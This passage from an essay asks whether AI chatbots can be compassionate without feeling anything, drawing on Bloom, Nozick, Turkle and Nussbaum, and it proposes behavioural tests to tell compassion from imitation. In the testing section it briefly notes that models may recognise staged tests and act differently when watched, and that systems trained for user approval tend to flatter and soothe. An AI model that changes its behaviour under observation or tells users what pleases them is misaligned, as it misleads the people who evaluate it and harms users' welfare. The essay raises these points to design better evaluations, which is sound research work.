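According to Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025), Perry has since told a conference that chatbots can express a wish to relieve someone's pain but are "just faking it" when they claim to share it. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* goes further and says that current AI has neither shared feeling nor concern. But it defines concern partly as a feeling, so that conclusion follows directly from assuming that AI feels nothing.

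*Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) compares empathic AI with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while they believe it is real. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life because they want friends, not just the experience of having them. Someone who feels cared for by a chatbot may be missing something in the same way, however pleasant the feeling is. The comparison explains why it matters whether a machine really cares, but it can't show that the machine doesn't. Also, most chatbot users know what they are talking to, unlike people in Nozick's machine.

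### Whether Bloom can deny that AI is compassionate

Bloom left open whether AI could really be empathic when he wrote with Inzlicht and colleagues, but in his 2025 interview with Nautilus he agreed with critics that AI lacks kindness, compassion, imagination and humour. He said, though, that AIs "do an excellent job of acting as if they have them", and he thought this was enough to make them appealing companions.

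The obvious explanation for Bloom's view that chatbots lack compassion is that he thinks they aren't conscious, though he doesn't give this as his reason. Elsewhere in the interview he says that there is "nobody home" in any chatbot, and that wiping them all out would make many people sad but would not otherwise be wrong. If this is his reason, he isn't contradicting his long-held view that people can be compassionate without empathy, as he may seem to be.

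If he accepts it, his views are consistent. But he must require more than consciousness for compassion, since a being that saw colours and heard music but cared about nobody would be conscious without being compassionate. So consciousness must matter because the caring itself has to be conscious.

The easiest position for Bloom is that compassion includes felt concern, which is how his sources, Ricard and Singer, understand it. A chatbot then fails to be compassionate because it feels no concern, and its lack of empathy is irrelevant. Bloom would only have to admit that rational compassion depends on a feeling, and he has more or less done so already by agreeing with Hume that people need an emotional push.

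Bloom would have more difficulty if he wanted to count people who feel no concern as compassionate. Suppose an effective altruist works out where her money will save the most lives and sends it there, but never feels anything for the people she saves. If Bloom calls her compassionate, he has to explain why a chatbot that made the same choice for the same reasons would not be. He could say that she knows what suffering is like, but the case of Mary suggests that someone can recognise that suffering is bad without knowing what it is like. He could also say that her reasons are really hers, while the chatbot only produces sentences about reasons. That may be true of present chatbots, but then the objection is about understanding and motivation, and he would need a further argument that these require consciousness.

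Bloom accepts a good enough performance as real intelligence, but he regards a performance of compassion as only acting. In the same interview he says that ChatGPT does brilliantly in difficult exams and mathematics competitions, and that refusing to call it smart is "just wordplay". The sociologist Sherry Turkle likewise holds, as Montemayor and colleagues report, that simulated intelligence may be intelligence but simulated emotion can't be emotion.

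Turkle's principle helps Bloom if compassion is an emotion, but it doesn't help him with everything on his list, since a joke that makes people laugh is funny whoever wrote it. Bloom may have just been agreeing with an interviewer's closing question, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a worked-out theory.

### The case for compassion without feeling

The best argument that a machine could be compassionate starts with people who no longer feel anything for those they help. After months of work in a refugee camp, a doctor may feel nothing when someone carries in a sick child. She may still notice which child has stopped crying, fight with officials over supplies, and give up her leave to stay. Few people would say she had lost her compassion. If her feelings never returned and she worked like this for another twenty years, it would be strange to say her compassion ended one day in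 the first year, when no patient noticed any change and she went on making the same decisions for the same reasons.

A defender can then ask what her feelings used to do. Concern normally draws a helper's attention to the person who is suffering, puts that person's need above the helper's convenience, and keeps the helper going. If something else does all this equally well, the missing feeling matters only to the helper, and compassion is supposed to be about the other person. Montemayor and colleagues come surprisingly close to agreeing when they say that the giver of empathy needs no particular felt state. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Denying that AI can be empathic because it can't feel holds it to a stricter standard than medicine usually applies.

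A sceptic will answer that the doctor once felt a great deal, and that her habits preserve what she learned then. She would probably also regret her numbness if she stopped to think about it. A system that feels nothing has no such history. A defender might say that a language model's habits come from feelings too, since it learned from people who had them, but learning from what other people wrote is not much like having felt what they felt.

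*Why care resists coding* raises a different objection, that AI can reproduce the outward signs of empathy without the accountability that caring involves. If a doctor neglects a child, the parents can blame her, and she can be ashamed. A chatbot can write an apology, but it is hard to see who is apologising. This is a serious reason to keep people in charge of patients' care, but less clearly a reason to deny that a system is compassionate. A small child who hugs a crying friend can be compassionate without being accountable for much.

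I'm inclined to compare the remaining disagreement to one about artificial legs.

If compassion is a way of treating people, a system without feelings could really have it, just as a man with an artificial leg really walks. If compassion is partly something the helper feels, the system can at best do what a compassionate person does, as an artificial leg can do what a natural leg does without being one. People use the word both ways. A judge can grant a compassionate release while feeling nothing, and people also say that they were overcome with compassion.

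How much an AI system's lack of feeling matters depends on its job. Schaich Borg and Read distinguish between answering medical questions, reminding an old man to take his tablets, and providing care, for example as a therapist. The first two jobs need tact and some understanding of the person. When a system provides care, some researchers think patients benefit only if they sense that the carer is truly motivated to help them, or even has real feelings about their joys and troubles.

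### Telling compassion from imitation

Researchers can find out whether a system is disposed to relieve suffering, or only to produce sentences that sound compassionate, without settling whether it is conscious. They can't do this by testing the sentences alone. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) introduces a Chatbot Compassion Quotient, based on nine prompts that include delivering difficult news and easing someone's frustration. A good imitation should do well on such prompts, so tests are more useful when a system that only imitates compassion would have no reason to help.

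One test is whether the system keeps helping when nobody seems to be watching. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to sort its invoices, and among them is a letter from a tenant whose heating has been off since November. Nobody has asked the agent about tenants, and nothing suggests that anyone will read its work closely. Researchers could check whether the agent mentions the letter, both with and without signs of supervision. A model may recognise a staged test, so searching the records of ordinary work for similar cases would be better still.

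The agent should also help when doing so means giving something up. A system that feels no loss can still give up things it otherwise tends to pursue, such as a finished task, a high score or the user's approval. Researchers could increase the time it takes the agent to report the tenant's letter about the heating, from a twentieth of the time allowed for the invoices to a fifth, then half. They could do the same with a letter about a misspelt name. If the agent gives up as much time for the spelling as for the heating, it isn't responding to suffering. Perry reports, in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), that the human effort people see in a response strongly predicts their trust, but this test measures what the system actually gives up.

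Unfamiliar cases help distinguish compassion from imitation, because a language model has read many letters of condolence but probably very little about a beekeeper who is ashamed of feeling relieved that his bees have died. A system that only imitates compassion is likely to tell him how sorry it is about the bees. A compassionate helper would notice the relief and the shame, or would at least ask how he feels. Many kind people would get this wrong at first, so how the system responds when he says it has misunderstood matters more than its first reply.

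The hardest test of compassion is a case where comforting someone conflicts with their welfare. Users reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, and training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, so a system optimized only for approval will tend to soothe. But a system that contradicts everybody would pass a test that checked only for unwelcome truths, so researchers would need pairs of cases. In one, a man with chest pain wants to hear that it is indigestion, and telling him otherwise might save his life. In the other, a widow is going over her husband's last evening and misremembers a detail that no longer makes any difference. A system concerned with people's welfare should correct the man and can let the widow's mistake stand.

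A system could pass all of these tests and feel nothing. Developers could also train a system to pass them, and the tests would no longer be valid if it learned only to recognise them. But if it learned to help people in new situations, even when it had something to lose and no one was watching, then under the account of compassion as a pattern it would be compassionate, not just imitating compassion. Many people would do badly on the same tests, as Batson's coin-tossers did on a simple test of fairness.

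### An unwelcome truth

Suppose the friend is in the ninth week of her recovery. At two in the morning she tells a chatbot that the man who used to visit every evening has dropped her, and she asks for help writing a message to end the friendship. Earlier in the conversation she mentioned telling him that she was sick of visitors. The chatbot says that this must be a lonely time, reminds her of what she told him, and suggests that he may think he is doing what she asked. She is furious and gives the reply a thumbs down, but the next day she calls him.

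If compassion is a feeling and the chatbot has none, its reply was not compassionate, however much good it did. A compassionate friend might have done the same. If her sister had felt deep sympathy and helped her write the message, the sister would have been compassionate on this account.

On Nussbaum's account, the chatbot's compassion depends on whether it judged her loneliness to be serious and counted her good among its own ends, supposing it can have any. The chatbot could write that it did, but training might have produced that statement whatever lay behind the reply. A better check would be to change the story so that the man had been cruel to her for years and she had good reason to be rid of him. A chatbot that was judging what mattered for her would not make excuses for him.

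If compassion is a desire, the chatbot was compassionate only if it told her the truth for her sake, and it may just correct mistakes. If it would also have interrupted her to say that she had the date of her operation wrong, then it was pursuing accuracy. Letting the date pass and bringing up only the remark about visitors would be some evidence that it was pursuing her good. Arpaly and Schroeder would require more than that, because her telephone call the next day is not a reward for a model that has stopped learning.

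If compassion is a pattern of behaviour, a single reply can't show much. The chatbot recognised that she was lonely, acknowledged it before correcting her, and lost her approval as a result, all of which counts in its favour. But to count as compassionate, it would have to treat other people the same way, including those whose troubles are less familiar and those who threaten to cancel their subscriptions. Its response to her anger also matters. If it apologised at once and wrote the message for her, it stopped acting in her interest as soon as she objected.
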